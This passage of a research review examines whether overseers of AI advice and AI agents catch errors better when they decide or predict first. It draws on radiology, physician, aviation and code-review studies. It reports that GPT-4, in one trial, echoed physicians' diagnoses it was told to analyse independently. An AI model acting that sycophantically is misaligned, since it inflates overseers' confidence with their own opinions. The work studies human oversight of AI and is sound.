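*Who Goes First?* studied experts doing something close to their normal job. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each dog. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional diagnoses before seeing the AI's assessment and could then revise them.

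When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start agreed that it was present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who decided first. That difference is only suggestive (p = 0.07, one-sided test). Findings near the AI's flagging threshold provide better evidence. The software showed a red triangle whenever the AI's confidence reached 60%, so findings just above and just below that threshold were nearly alike except for the triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI first reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. For those who decided first, the figures were 25% and 40%. The triangle apparently had a much weaker effect on radiologists who had already decided.

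There was almost no anchoring on findings that need urgent care, where agreement with the AI's flags was 67% among radiologists who saw them from the start and 65% among those who decided first. For less critical findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into urgent findings whatever the AI showed. If overseers behave the same way, deciding first will help little with the dangerous commands they already watch for and more with changes that look minor, as the developer's database script might.

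Participants who decided first deferred less to the AI's bad advice, but they also made less use of its good advice. On findings where radiologists usually agree, which are those where the correct answer is most certain, participants who decided first were right 94% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 96% for those who saw the AI's answer first. When the AI was wrong, they were right 66% of the time, compared with 62%. With 19 participants, either difference could be chance, but the pattern matches the one in the meal experiment.

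If we take these percentages at face value, deciding first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. The AI in this experiment was wrong on about 6% of findings. If an AI is right in 950 of 1,000 judgments, for example, deciding first adds 19 errors among those 950 and prevents 2 among the other 50.

However, some errors do more harm than others. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, deciding first would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer were about ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That is plausible for the developer, who would lose a few minutes by questioning a sound script but a month of payment history by approving a bad one. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, accepting a wrong answer would have to be about fifty times as harmful.

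Deciding first did not measurably slow the radiologists down: the two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per X-ray. But individual radiologists' times ranged from about one minute to more than six, so the experiment could have missed a modest slowdown. Those who decided first felt that the AI sped them up less, rating the gain at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group. They also called its help useful for fewer images, 17% compared with 36%.

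### Entrenchment in the first answer

The eight radiologists who decided first made 10,560 judgments and revised 70 of them after seeing the AI's assessment. Even when they disagreed with its flags, they changed their minds only about 5% of the time. The AI was right on 94% of findings and they were right on 90%, so they would probably have been more accurate if they had revised more often. Deciding first appears to have protected them from wrong advice largely by leading them to disregard advice in general, and many spent very little time looking at the AI's assessment.

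Psychologists have several explanations for this entrenchment. People dislike abandoning work they have already done, and they look for evidence that supports what they have said. They also tend to regret a decision more if they reversed it, even when the reversal improved the result. Fogliato and colleagues add the practical point that a second step makes people reopen an analysis they had finished.

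The radiologists could mark a finding for a colleague's second opinion. When they saw something that the AI had not flagged, those who had the AI's assessment from the start asked for a second opinion 11% of the time, and those who had decided first asked 6% of the time. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. These numbers are noisy, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. But an overseer records a prediction so that a mismatch will prompt her to check more carefully, and here the radiologists who had decided first asked for a second opinion less often when they disagreed with the AI.

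The physicians in a 2026 trial were much more willing to change their answers. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, 27 physicians consulted the AI from the start. The other 43 first answered using ordinary reference works, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The system produced its own analysis and a table of where the two agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of each diagnosis. The physicians then had to keep or revise their answers.

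Those who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Their scores on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment, rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Fourteen people in this group never discussed the case with the AI beyond the required input, but all of them still changed something.

It isn't clear why the physicians revised so much more than the veterinary radiologists. The table of disagreements may have helped, as may having to decide explicitly whether to revise. The AI also outperformed the physicians by a wider margin, averaging 87% on its own, and they may have noticed. Entrenchment doesn't seem inevitable, and how a procedure presents the disagreement may matter as much as committing first.

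Deciding first still gave no advantage in this trial. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% overall and those who decided first scored 82%, a difference too small for a trial of this size to distinguish from chance. Those who saw the AI first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026). After the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions, deciding first also took longer, 723 seconds per case compared with 631.

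### When the AI sees the person's answer

Unlike the veterinary radiologists, the decide-first physicians were at a disadvantage because the AI received their answers together with the case. It was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's view, but it evidently failed to. Everett and colleagues took 29 cases from each group and checked how often the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses. It did in 48% of the cases where the AI had received those diagnoses. In the cases where it had not, its list contained all three diagnoses that a physician in the other group had given for the same case only 3% of the time.

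The researchers ran this check after noticing the pattern in the transcripts. The sample is small, but the gap is very wide. When an AI repeats a physician's diagnoses, she gains confidence without learning anything new, and some of their apparent agreement is her own opinion counted twice. Everett and colleagues link this to sycophancy, which they attribute partly to training that rewards answers people like.

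Models newer than GPT-4 may keep their analysis more independent, but the same thing could happen to the developer if her agent can read her note. The agent might then stay within the files she named even if the bug is elsewhere, so she would learn very little from seeing that its actions matched her prediction.

### How far advice still moves people who have answered

Recording people's first answers is useful for measurement even if it doesn't change anyone's behaviour. When someone's final answer matches the AI's, an observer without a first answer to compare can't tell whether the person followed the AI or reached the same view independently. For this reason, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment with online workers, collected their choices before showing them the AI's recommendation. An organisation could likewise use first answers to measure how often an AI's output changes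 its overseers' minds.

Researchers often express this influence as a "weight of advice":

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first estimates 20%, sees the AI suggest 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means adopting it entirely. In experiments with human advisers, people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, which is less than they should give it if the adviser is as accurate as they are.

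Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a related method with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In a statistical model of their final estimates, their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.48 under a ten-second time limit and 0.41 without one. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI.

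The experts' average error fell with the AI's help, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. But the estimate also has to fall on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of genetic test, and by that measure the AI did slightly more harm than good. In 67 of 560 estimates, an expert crossed the threshold to the AI's side. The change was right 29 times and wrong 38 times. Rosbach and colleagues count the 38 wrong changes, 7% of all estimates, as automation bias.

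The pathologists had probably forgotten most of their first answers, which were two weeks old. The experiment seems to show that advice sways even experts who have already answered, but it is little evidence about people who have just committed to an answer. Some experts would also have crossed the threshold on a second look anyway, and no group made both estimates without the AI. I would hesitate to call a weight of 0.44 anchoring, since moving about halfway towards independent and competent advice is reasonable.

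In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, people did answer shortly before they saw the AI's view.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants ranked stocks, saw an AI's ranking and could then revise their own. Those who had disagreed most with the AI tended to move furthest towards it (a correlation of 0.40), although they also rated its advice as less sound. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since someone who already agrees with the AI has no room to move. Still, writing down a ranking did not stop participants from changing it.

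People can have good or bad reasons for changing their decision after seeing the AI's answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents graded mammograms and then reassessed them with an AI's output. They sometimes changed a grade because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

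When the task is to write an answer, people can also keep both their own answer and the AI's. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, had 34 people answer questions about company policy from a reference document, with AI suggestions that were wrong half the time. About a third of the participants had to write their own answer before seeing the AI's in some of the tasks. Participants often added the AI's text to an answer that was already correct, even when the two contradicted each other.

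Ashktorab and colleagues, citing Buçinca and colleagues, expected cognitive forcing to limit the damage from wrong suggestions. The three forcing steps they tried improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce that damage. This task is perhaps the most similar of all these to software work, where a developer could easily merge her own patch with the agent's and ship both.

No meta-analysis seems to have pooled the decide-first experiments yet, and they differ so much in task and measure that an average might not mean much. Sánchez describes good use of AI as forming one's own hypotheses first and then checking disagreements, but presents this as a conceptual framework that nobody has yet tied to patient outcomes. Together, the experiments make it fairly likely that people who decide first follow an AI's wrong advice somewhat less often, but they give no good reason to expect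 better decisions overall when the AI is more accurate than the person.

### When the AI acts instead of advising

In all of these experiments, the person produced the final answer with the AI's help. An agent produces the work itself, and the overseer accepts it, rejects it or sends it back. A radiologist who ignores an AI's suggestion loses only that suggestion, but a developer who prefers her own fix to the agent's has to write it or have the agent start again, so entrenchment would be worse for her. The agent may also have run the database script before she compares it with her prediction.

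Disagreement is also harder to interpret when the AI is an agent. A dog's X-ray either shows a finding or doesn't, so when the radiologist and the AI disagree, one of them is wrong. But two sound fixes for the same bug may share almost no code, so a developer learns little from seeing that the agent's fix differs from hers. She learns more if the agent's fix touches a system that neither fix should need.

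Deciding first took the veterinary radiologists no extra time, because they had to examine each X-ray anyway and it only changed when they saw the AI's view. That probably won't hold for the developer either. Working out her own fix might take an afternoon, and that is the work she wanted to delegate. She realistically has time only for a rough sketch, and nobody has tested whether a sketch protects people from anchoring as well as a full answer does.

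Predicting what the agent will do takes less effort than deciding the answer oneself, and Buçinca and colleagues offer one hint that it might work in a similar way. They suggest that forward-simulation tasks, in which people predict the AI's output, force people to pay attention to the AI and could be regarded as a strong form of cognitive forcing. They warn that experiments using these tasks therefore make explanations look more helpful than they are in practice. Asking an overseer for predictions would be meant to force this attention, but whether it helps her catch errors is untested.

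People may also defend a forecast less stubbornly than a diagnosis, because being wrong about what a machine will do is not very embarrassing. But a forecast gives them less help in judging the AI's work. The veterinary radiologists could return to their own reading of the X-ray when the AI disagreed, while a developer who predicted only which files would change still has to work out whether the database script is right.

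## Simulator and field studies of pilots who anticipate the autopilot

Airline pilots come closer to recording predictions than radiologists who make a diagnosis before seeing an AI's, because an autopilot acts instead of advising, and pilots learn to work out what it will do next and check that it does. Aviation has decades of experience with this, a good deal of official guidance, and thousands of incident reports, but very few experiments that test whether anticipating the autopilot helps.

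### Anticipation on one descent

An airliner's autopilot has several modes. In one mode it follows the altitudes and speeds the crew has entered in the flight computer, and in another it holds a chosen rate of descent. The flight mode annunciator, a line of abbreviations on the main display, shows which mode is active. The "pilot flying" controls the aircraft, by hand or through the autopilot, while the "pilot monitoring" checks the flight path and speaks up if something is wrong.

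Suppose air traffic control tells a crew to descend and cross a certain point between 15,000 and 16,000 feet. The pilot flying says aloud where he will start down, and asks the pilot monitoring to remind him if he misses it. He names the mode he expects the autopilot to enter, and the altitude and speed he expects at the crossing. Once he has set the autopilot, both pilots check whether the annunciator shows that mode. They keep watching the altitude and speed, because an aircraft in the right mode can still arrive too high. If anything differs from what he said, the pilot monitoring calls it out, and the pilot flying changes the setting or takes over by hand.

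*A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014) contains the elements of this routine. The Flight Safety Foundation published it for a working group of airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and US government agencies. The guide also reprints a report from an Airbus crew who missed this kind of crossing in March 2013. After the captain adjusted the descent, both pilots believed the captain had switched the autopilot back to following the programmed altitudes, but it was holding a rate of descent. The pilots had become absorbed in a discussion, and the aircraft crossed the point at 14,000 feet.

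Both pilots had a clear expectation of what the autopilot would do, but they didn't compare it with the display. Their confidence may have made them less likely to look. The Flight Safety Foundation warns of "expectation bias", in which people think they see what they expect to see. A developer who has firmly predicted that an agent will leave the customer database alone could likewise skim past the database script. This is another reason to have software compare her list of files with the agent's.

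### Automation surprise

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operators did not expect. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, looked for such events in reports that airline crews filed with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System in 2012. Of 558 reports that mentioned automation, 234 described an automation surprise. Pilots choose which incidents to report, so these figures do not show how often surprises happen. They also leave out every case in which nobody noticed the unexpected behavior.

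In 149 of the 234 cases, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. Pilots were usually the first to spot a problem, but air traffic controllers noticed before the pilots 63% of the time when the aircraft strayed sideways from its course. More than half of the surprises came during arrival and approach, when crews are busy and controllers often change their instructions, while 13% came during cruise.

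Trippe and Mauro could identify what triggered the surprise in 213 cases, and in 140 of those it was something the pilots had done. Often the autopilot was doing exactly what the pilots had told it to do, but they thought they had told it something else. In 73 of the 140 cases, the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control.

The same may well be true of coding agents. When a developer finds a change she did not predict, the cause may be an ambiguity in her request, so she should probably reread it before blaming the agent. A prediction record could help here in a way that an ordinary review does not, because she will not discover that her instructions were wrong if she checks the agent's work only against them.

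After the automation surprised them, crews kept using the same level of automation in 95 of the 200 cases where Trippe and Mauro could tell what happened next. This fits a mismatch rule that requires an overseer to inspect the unexpected part of the agent's work but doesn't automatically reject all of it.

### The official advice and its basis

Airlines were teaching anticipation well before the 2014 guide. *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety* (Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes, 2002) describes a US Airways programme that taught pilots to "mentally fly the aircraft" even when the autopilot or the other pilot was flying. The airline renamed the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring" and taught a four-step routine for changing the autopilot's settings: confirm the entry with the other pilot, activate it, monitor the display, and intervene if necessary.

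Its instructors also planted subtle faults in simulator sessions, such as an autopilot that failed to level off at the right altitude. Trainees tended to miss these at first, but usually understood the importance of monitoring by the third session. Sumwalt and colleagues give no figures for this improvement, and the airline was still looking for a way to compare monitoring before and after the programme. They warn instructors not to plant too many faults, because trainees may feel harassed.

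The Flight Safety Foundation recommends that instructors ask pilots to name the mode they expect next, instead of reading out the one on the display. Naming the next mode takes some understanding of how the autopilot works, while reading the display only takes knowing the abbreviations. The Foundation also suggests that airlines consider requiring pilots to say aloud every mode they expect. This is the closest the official advice comes to recording predictions, although nobody writes them down.

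A 2013 rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave airlines until March 2019 to include monitoring in their scenario-based pilot training. *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), an FAA advisory circular that the agency lists as active, gives guidance on monitoring duties and on designing and updating standard procedures.

Official endorsement isn't evidence of how well the practice works, because the working group based its recommendations on what some airlines were already doing and on its members' expertise, and did not test them in a trial. The group estimated that pilots miss one standard callout, made 1,000 feet before the aircraft levels off, about a third of the time. Overseers could also fail to record predictions, even if a rule required them to.

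The research that the guide cites gives better evidence of the problem than of the remedy. In a 2007 simulator experiment, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of experienced pilots and found that the pilots failed to check the annunciator at about a third of mode changes. During the climb, the experimenters made the annunciator show the wrong mode. About two-thirds of the pilots looked straight at it, but none of them reported the error, though the experimenters had asked them to report anything unusual. Getting people to look is therefore not enough, and they may also need a definite idea of what they should see, though this experiment did not test whether that would help.

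Forming expectations also takes attention, so doing it at the wrong moment can be dangerous. In February 2005, a business jet approaching Pueblo, Colorado, was assigned a different runway from the one its crew had expected. The pilots had time to talk through the new approach immediately, but they put it off until they were also slowing the aircraft for landing. Their airspeed fell while they discussed what they would do if they had to abandon the approach. The jet stalled and crashed, killing all eight people on board. Investigators concluded that the late briefing had distracted the crew.

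US Airways found a similar pattern in its flight audit. Crews who briefed the approach after starting the descent made 1.6 times as many errors in the rest of the flight as crews who briefed earlier. Late runway changes could account for some of this, since they delay the briefing and make the descent harder. Still, it seems sensible for the developer to write her prediction before the agent starts, when nothing else needs her attention.

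### An hour of training in the simulator

In *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance* (2021), NASA researchers Billman, Mumaw and colleagues tested whether training in anticipation improves performance. They recruited 19 first officers, with a median of 7,000 flight hours, from a major US airline. Each flew two descents in a Boeing 737 simulator, took an hour of training, and flew two more, always as the pilot monitoring. The captain was secretly working for the researchers and made deliberate mistakes for the first officer to catch.

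The descents contained 15 challenges, such as the captain selecting the wrong mode or a controller shortening the route so that the aircraft was suddenly too high. The researchers scored each response from 1 (clearly unacceptable) to 4 (ideal), mostly by what the first officer said or did.

In one challenge, which closely resembles a permission prompt, the captain asked for more flap while the aircraft was flying too fast to extend it safely. Eight of the 19 first officers got the lowest score. Those who failed moved the lever as soon as the captain asked instead of waiting for the right speed.

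The training presented monitoring as "flying ahead of the plane". It taught a cycle in which pilots decide what they most need to know, find that information, compare it with what they expect, and work out whether they need to act. The first officers drew this cycle, applied it to the flights they had just made, and explained what another pilot should have been doing in a recording they watched. Other slides covered what information to share with the other pilot and when, and the first officers recalled moments in the simulator when they had shared information.

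The average score rose from 2.80 before the training to 3.23 after it, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.004). Thirteen pilots improved, five got worse and one stayed the same. They handled 80 challenges successfully in the first session and 103 in the second, out of roughly 140 planned per session. They did not get measurably faster, averaging 103 seconds to resolve a challenge before the training and 97 after it.

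Pilots who started with the harder pair of descents improved from 2.51 to 3.19, while those who started with the easier pair improved only from 3.17 to 3.28. Much of the first group's improvement probably came from moving to easier descents. Averaging the two groups' gains roughly cancels the difference in difficulty and leaves an improvement of about 0.4 points, so the order of the descents doesn't seem to explain the overall improvement.

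A more serious weakness is that no group flew both sessions without the training. Billman and colleagues acknowledge that the first session alone might have produced the improvement. The pilots had just spent an hour with a captain who kept making mistakes, which could have led them to watch him more closely when they flew with him again. The second session came straight after the training, so the experiment also can't show whether the benefit lasts.

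Even if the training worked, anticipation may not have been the reason. The training also taught pilots to speak up, and the scores depended largely on whether they did. An initial look at the eye-tracking data showed no difference in where pilots looked before and after training, so they may have been noticing the same things as before and mentioning more of them. That would be valuable in a cockpit, but it is less relevant to a developer who works alone.

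The experiment also tested switching off the flight director, a marker on the main display that shows the pilot where to steer. The researchers thought it might monopolise the attention of the pilot monitoring, who does not need to steer, and that these pilots would look around more without it. Instead, they spent more of the final approach looking at the main display with the marker off (49%) than with it on (41%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The marker made no difference to how well they handled the challenges, but none of these came during the final approach.

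The researchers examined eye movements more closely in four challenges where the useful information was on a known display. Pilots who succeeded seemed to shift their attention to the display that mattered for each problem, while the others divided their attention in much the same way each time. This fits the idea that pilots who monitor well look for the answer to a particular question. But only a handful of pilots failed each challenge, and the researchers treated the comparison as exploratory.

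### A tutorial on posing and testing expectations

A later NASA study put the idea into an online course. In *Initial Measures Show Web-Delivered Learning Module Improves Pilots' Monitoring & Anticipation*, Billman, Corry and colleagues describe monitoring as mainly comparing the aircraft's current state with what the pilot expects. Their tutorial taught pilots to form and test expectations during a descent, for instance by working out in advance where the aircraft might struggle to lose enough height and speed. It also taught them what to discuss before the descent began.

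Thirty-eight US airline pilots, half of them captains, completed the tutorial on their own computers. They took one version of a multiple-choice test before the tutorial and another two days after it, with the order of the versions balanced across the group. Their average score on the 15 questions about the tutorial's content rose from 53.9% to 80.0%, and all but one pilot improved.

Scores rose by 33.7 percentage points on questions about the tutorial's core concepts, the largest gain, by 21.2 points on managing the aircraft's height and speed, and by 17.1 points on communication. Pilots were unlikely to know the core concepts beforehand, so some of the gain probably came from learning new terms, although other questions asked pilots to choose an action in a short scenario. In a more realistic task, pilots prepared a briefing for a descent, and they mentioned an emerging threat at the airport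 more often after the tutorial. The researchers had not yet analysed those briefings in full.

This study also had no control group. Taking the first test may have taught the pilots something, even without feedback. Billman and colleagues hoped to run a version in which some pilots take both tests without the tutorial, but considered it more important to test whether the benefit carries over to a simulator. Pilots can evidently learn the principles of anticipation from a short course, but choosing the right answer on a laptop is much easier than noticing an unexpected mode during a busy descent.

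### What flight audits show

The largest body of data comes from ordinary flights. In a line operations safety audit, an observer sits in the cockpit, records the threats and errors the crew encounter, and rates their teamwork, including how well they monitor. The Flight Safety Foundation reports results from more than 15,000 observations in 70 such audits worldwide. The table below groups crews by how well they monitored before take-off.

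| Monitoring rating | Errors mismanaged per flight | Flights with a mismanaged error |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2.1 | 72% |
| Marginal | 1.3 | 57% |
| Good | 0.7 | 38% |
| Outstanding | 0.7 | 39% |

Crews rated poor or marginal mismanaged about two to three times as many errors as the better crews, and about two to three times as often got the aircraft into an undesired state, one that could have become unsafe. Burian's NASA workshop slides, *Flight Path Monitoring* (2016), give the same ratios for "more than 14,000 flights" but attribute them to an audit at one US airline. The Foundation's account is probably more reliable, because its guide includes the underlying table and its working group included a representative of the organisation that keeps the archive.

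These figures do not show that better monitoring caused the difference. As the Flight Safety Foundation notes, a tired or overloaded crew may both monitor badly and make more errors. The same observer also rated the monitoring and recorded the errors, and may well have given a crew a lower monitoring rating after seeing them mishandle an error.

The figures are even weaker evidence about anticipation. Observers rated whether crews actively checked their instruments, their settings and each other, using a definition that does not mention expectations. A crew could have earned a high rating by checking everything carefully without predicting anything. To isolate anticipation, researchers would have to assign some crews to state what they expect and others to check equally often without stating expectations.

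### How overseeing an AI agent differs

An autopilot has a limited set of modes, each described in manuals. A pilot who knows the current mode and settings can in principle work out what the autopilot will do next. If it does something else, usually something has failed or somebody has made a mistake. A coding agent can fix the same bug in many ways and may choose a different one next time, so the developer's predictions will be wrong more often even when the agent's work is sound, and she will learn less from each wrong prediction. Many pilots misunderstand parts of their autopilots even though the logic is published, so she can hardly expect to know an agent as well as pilots should know their autopilots under the guidance.

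Pilots also rarely need to separate what they expect from what they require. On the descent described earlier, the crew expected to cross the point between 15,000 and 16,000 feet because air traffic control had told them to. If the aircraft crosses it at 14,000 feet, their prediction is wrong and they have broken the instruction. But an AI agent that edits a file its overseer didn't expect may have done nothing wrong. Success in aviation could therefore come from checking clear requirements, with prediction adding little.

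Training and teamwork also matter. The first officers in the simulator experiment had flown for thousands of hours, and their only job during the test was to monitor. More than half of the challenges involved a mistake by the captain, so the experiment partly tested how well they supervised a colleague. A developer usually has no second person who hears her prediction and can point out when the agent departs from it, and she may be doing other work while the agent runs.

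Pilots mostly keep their expectations in their heads or say them aloud. A spoken expectation alerts the other pilot but leaves no record to reread, so it gives little protection against hindsight bias. Writing expectations down would be impractical during a descent, when they change every few minutes. The developer can write one note before a task begins and compare it with the result afterward, but unlike the pilots, she can't correct a deviation as it develops.

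## Software experiments: tests written before code, and the order of code review

Pilots who anticipate the autopilot must keep comparing the aircraft's behavior with what they expect, and sometimes they stop. Programmers can leave much of that comparison to a computer. An automated test is a short program that runs a piece of code and checks the result against an answer someone wrote down beforehand. In test-driven development, programmers write each test before the code it checks. This makes the test similar to a prediction record, except that it specifies what the code must do rather than forecasting what it will do.

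Researchers have run many experiments on whether writing tests before code helps. In a few other experiments, they changed what code reviewers read first or what they knew to look for.

### A worked example

Suppose the developer decides to fix the double charge herself. A customer who has paid $30 for a 30-day month moves to the $60 plan halfway through it. The new plan costs $30 more a month and half the month remains, so the customer owes another $15. She writes this test before she changes anything:

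```python
def test_upgrade_halfway_through_month():
    customer = Customer(monthly_price=30)
    customer.change_plan(new_price=60, day=16, days_in_month=30)
    assert customer.extra_charges == [15]
```

The last line requires exactly one extra charge, of $15. When she runs the test it fails, because the faulty code produces two charges of $15. She needs to see this failure, because a test that passed now would not detect the bug. She then changes the code until the test passes. Next she tidies the code, perhaps by merging two functions that do the same calculation, and reruns all her tests in case the tidying broke something. Then she writes the next test, for a customer who moves to a cheaper plan. Advocates recommend keeping each cycle to about five minutes, and ten at most.

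The test doesn't depend on her attention. If an agent rewrites the billing code a year later and brings back the double charge, the test will fail even if she has forgotten the bug and is approving everything the agent shows her. The test only helps if someone runs it and acts on the failure, but software can do both, and many teams automatically block any change that fails a test.

### Whether it helps to write the tests first

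Rafique and Misic (2013), in *The Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality and Productivity*, combined 27 studies and found that test-driven development slightly improved how well the finished code worked and had little or no effect on how fast people produced it. In industrial studies, the gain in quality and the drop in productivity were both much larger.

These results don't isolate the effect of order. In the academic studies, Rafique and Misic found a larger gain in quality where the test-driven group put substantially more effort into testing than the comparison group. Some of the benefit may therefore come from more testing rather than from writing the tests first.

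*A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (Santos, Vegas and colleagues, 2020) used a closer comparison. In 12 experiments with 411 participants at eight universities and four companies, people either wrote tests first or worked in similarly short steps but wrote each test after the code. The researchers scored each finished program by the percentage of their own tests it passed. People who wrote tests first scored about 7 points lower on average. The 95% confidence interval ran from 14.5 points lower to 0.4 points higher, so the two methods may be equally good, but a large advantage for writing tests first looks unlikely for similar participants.

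The participants were all new to both methods and worked on small exercises during a training course. Results also varied widely between sites. At one company, people who wrote tests first scored 43% and the others 68%, while at another the test-first group scored 68% and the others 50%.

The second company's result rests on only 14 scores. It probably comes from the experiment at the gaming company Paf that Santos, Spisak and colleagues describe in *Improving Development Practices through Experimentation* (2018). In that experiment, test-driven development beat both the test-last method and the programmers' usual way of working. *Does the performance of TDD hold across software companies and premises?* (2018) reports four experiments at two other companies, where the test-last method did better. The test-last method's advantage was largest among people with the most testing experience, who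 may have had the strongest habits to break.

Santos, Vegas and colleagues suggest that earlier studies were more favourable partly because most of them compared test-driven development with "waterfall" development, in which testing comes after all the coding and there are no short cycles. A team that moves from waterfall to test-driven development changes both the order and the size of its steps. Many of the most impressive results also come from company projects that ran for years, which gave people time to get used to the method but often meant comparing two different systems.

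Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2016), in *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, tried to separate the effect of writing tests first from the effect of working in small steps. They recorded how 39 professionals worked on programming tasks during five-day workshops at two companies, which gave 82 usable observations. For each observation, they measured the length of the development cycles, how much that length varied, how often tests came first, and how much of the work was refactoring.

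Code quality was higher when cycles were shorter and steadier, but the share of cycles that began with a test made no important difference. In the best-fitting statistical model, each extra minute in a person's typical cycle was associated with a quality score about a third of a point lower, out of 100. More tidying was also associated with lower scores, perhaps because people added new, untested code while tidying.

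I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures. The model explained only about 12% of the variation in quality, and the apparent benefit of a steady rhythm was not statistically significant once the model included cycle length. Three-quarters of the observations had typical cycles under nine minutes, so much of the apparent gain from shorter cycles depends on a few people who worked in very long stretches. Nobody assigned people to work in short steps, and better programmers may simply prefer to. On average, participants wrote tests first in only about a third of their cycles, so the study provides little evidence about people who always do.

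Still, these studies give little support to the idea that test-driven development works because developers commit to something first. If small steps matter more, the developer might gain more by splitting the agent's task into pieces and checking each one than by writing a longer note at the start.

However, the order could matter more when an agent writes the code. The participants in these experiments wrote both the tests and the code, so they knew what they had intended whichever came first. A developer who writes a test after reading an agent's code may only describe what the code does. None of these experiments had a condition that would reveal this problem.

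### What reviewers read first

*Comparing the Defect Reduction Benefits of Code Inspection and Test-Driven Development* (2012) describes an experiment in which computer science students completed the same assignment with test-driven development, a structured review of the code, both or neither. Review reduced defects more than test-driven development did, but it cost more. An overseer's work is closer to reviewing code than to programming, so experiments on how people review code are more directly relevant than experiments on how they write it.

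In one such experiment, 92 people, most of them working developers, reviewed changes to an open-source Pac-Man game in their web browsers. The two changes contained nine bugs, most of which the researchers had planted, and five maintainability problems such as misleading names. Some reviewers saw the tests first, some saw the production code (the code that players run) first, and some saw only the production code. Those who had both could switch between them freely.

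| What reviewers saw | Bugs found in production code | Bugs found in tests | Maintainability problems found in production code | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests first | 28% | 40% | 8% | 7 min 11 s |
| Production code first | 33% | 17% | 21% | 6 min 27 s |
| Production code only | 28% | – | 18% | 5 min 29 s |

People who started with the tests found more than twice as many of the bugs in the tests but fewer than half as many of the maintainability problems in the production code. The differences in production bugs found and time taken could easily be due to chance. Reading order therefore seems to have shifted the reviewers' attention without increasing it. It would make sense to put the files an overseer did not predict at the top of her list, though she would then give less attention to the files she did predict.

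Reviewers who read the tests first found no more bugs in the production code than reviewers who never saw the tests, even though a test describes what the code should do. Some of the tests contained bugs, which made them a poor guide, and the reviewers had not written them. Still, the result suggests that seeing a statement of the requirements is not enough to make people better at spotting violations.

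Automated checks may also change what reviewers pay attention to. Sun and colleagues (2026) replicated Spadini, Aniche and colleagues' *When testing meets code review* (2018), a study of how reviewers discuss test code. They found that after projects adopted GitHub Actions, a service that can run tests automatically on every change, reviewers talked less about defects and how to improve the tests. Reviewers could have become complacent, or the automatic checks could have left fewer defects to discuss.

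### Telling reviewers what to look for

A checklist is another way to decide, before a review, what deserves attention. Researchers tested this with 67 developers, who reviewed three code changes containing 22 defects in total. One group had no guidance, another had a checklist, and a third had to follow a checklist step by step. The groups found 7%, 10% and 7% of the defects, respectively, differences far too small to distinguish from chance. The third group took about 30 minutes longer than the others.

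The review tasks were probably too hard for the experiment to reveal much about checklists. On each of the three changes, at least half the reviewers found nothing, and many could not answer basic questions about the code they had just read. The ordinary checklist may have helped people work more efficiently on the most complex change. But neither a checklist nor a prediction record can do much for people who don't understand the code.

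Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, found a much larger effect from a simple instruction. They asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review a code change with two security flaws. The change put sensitive information in an error message and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break.

Of the 33 reviewers with no special instructions, 3% found the first flaw and 21% found the second. Of the 41 who were told that the researchers were interested in security, 46% found the first and 61% found the second. Two other groups were told the same thing and given a security checklist, but did not do significantly better, even when the researchers had tailored the checklist to the flaws.

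This seems to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that instructions do not prevent automation bias. The difference may be that Braz and colleagues told people to look for a specific kind of fault in a single review, rather than giving them a standing request to be careful. Several reviewers who did not get the instruction said they had been concentrating on other things, such as code structure. Others didn't know that MD5 was unsafe, and one thought it was a good choice.

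Braz and colleagues removed other problems from the code before the experiment, so we can't tell from the results whether reviewers who look for security flaws miss more faults of other kinds. They may well miss more, given what happened when people read tests first. More than two-thirds of the people who opened the experiment dropped out before the end, so those who stayed may have been unusually conscientious.

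A prediction record could work a little like the security instruction. A developer who has written that the agent will not change the customer database has named one thing to check, which probably makes her more likely to notice a change to it. But if the record helps in this way, a note to check the database might work just as well without any prediction.

### Confirming tests that an AI proposes

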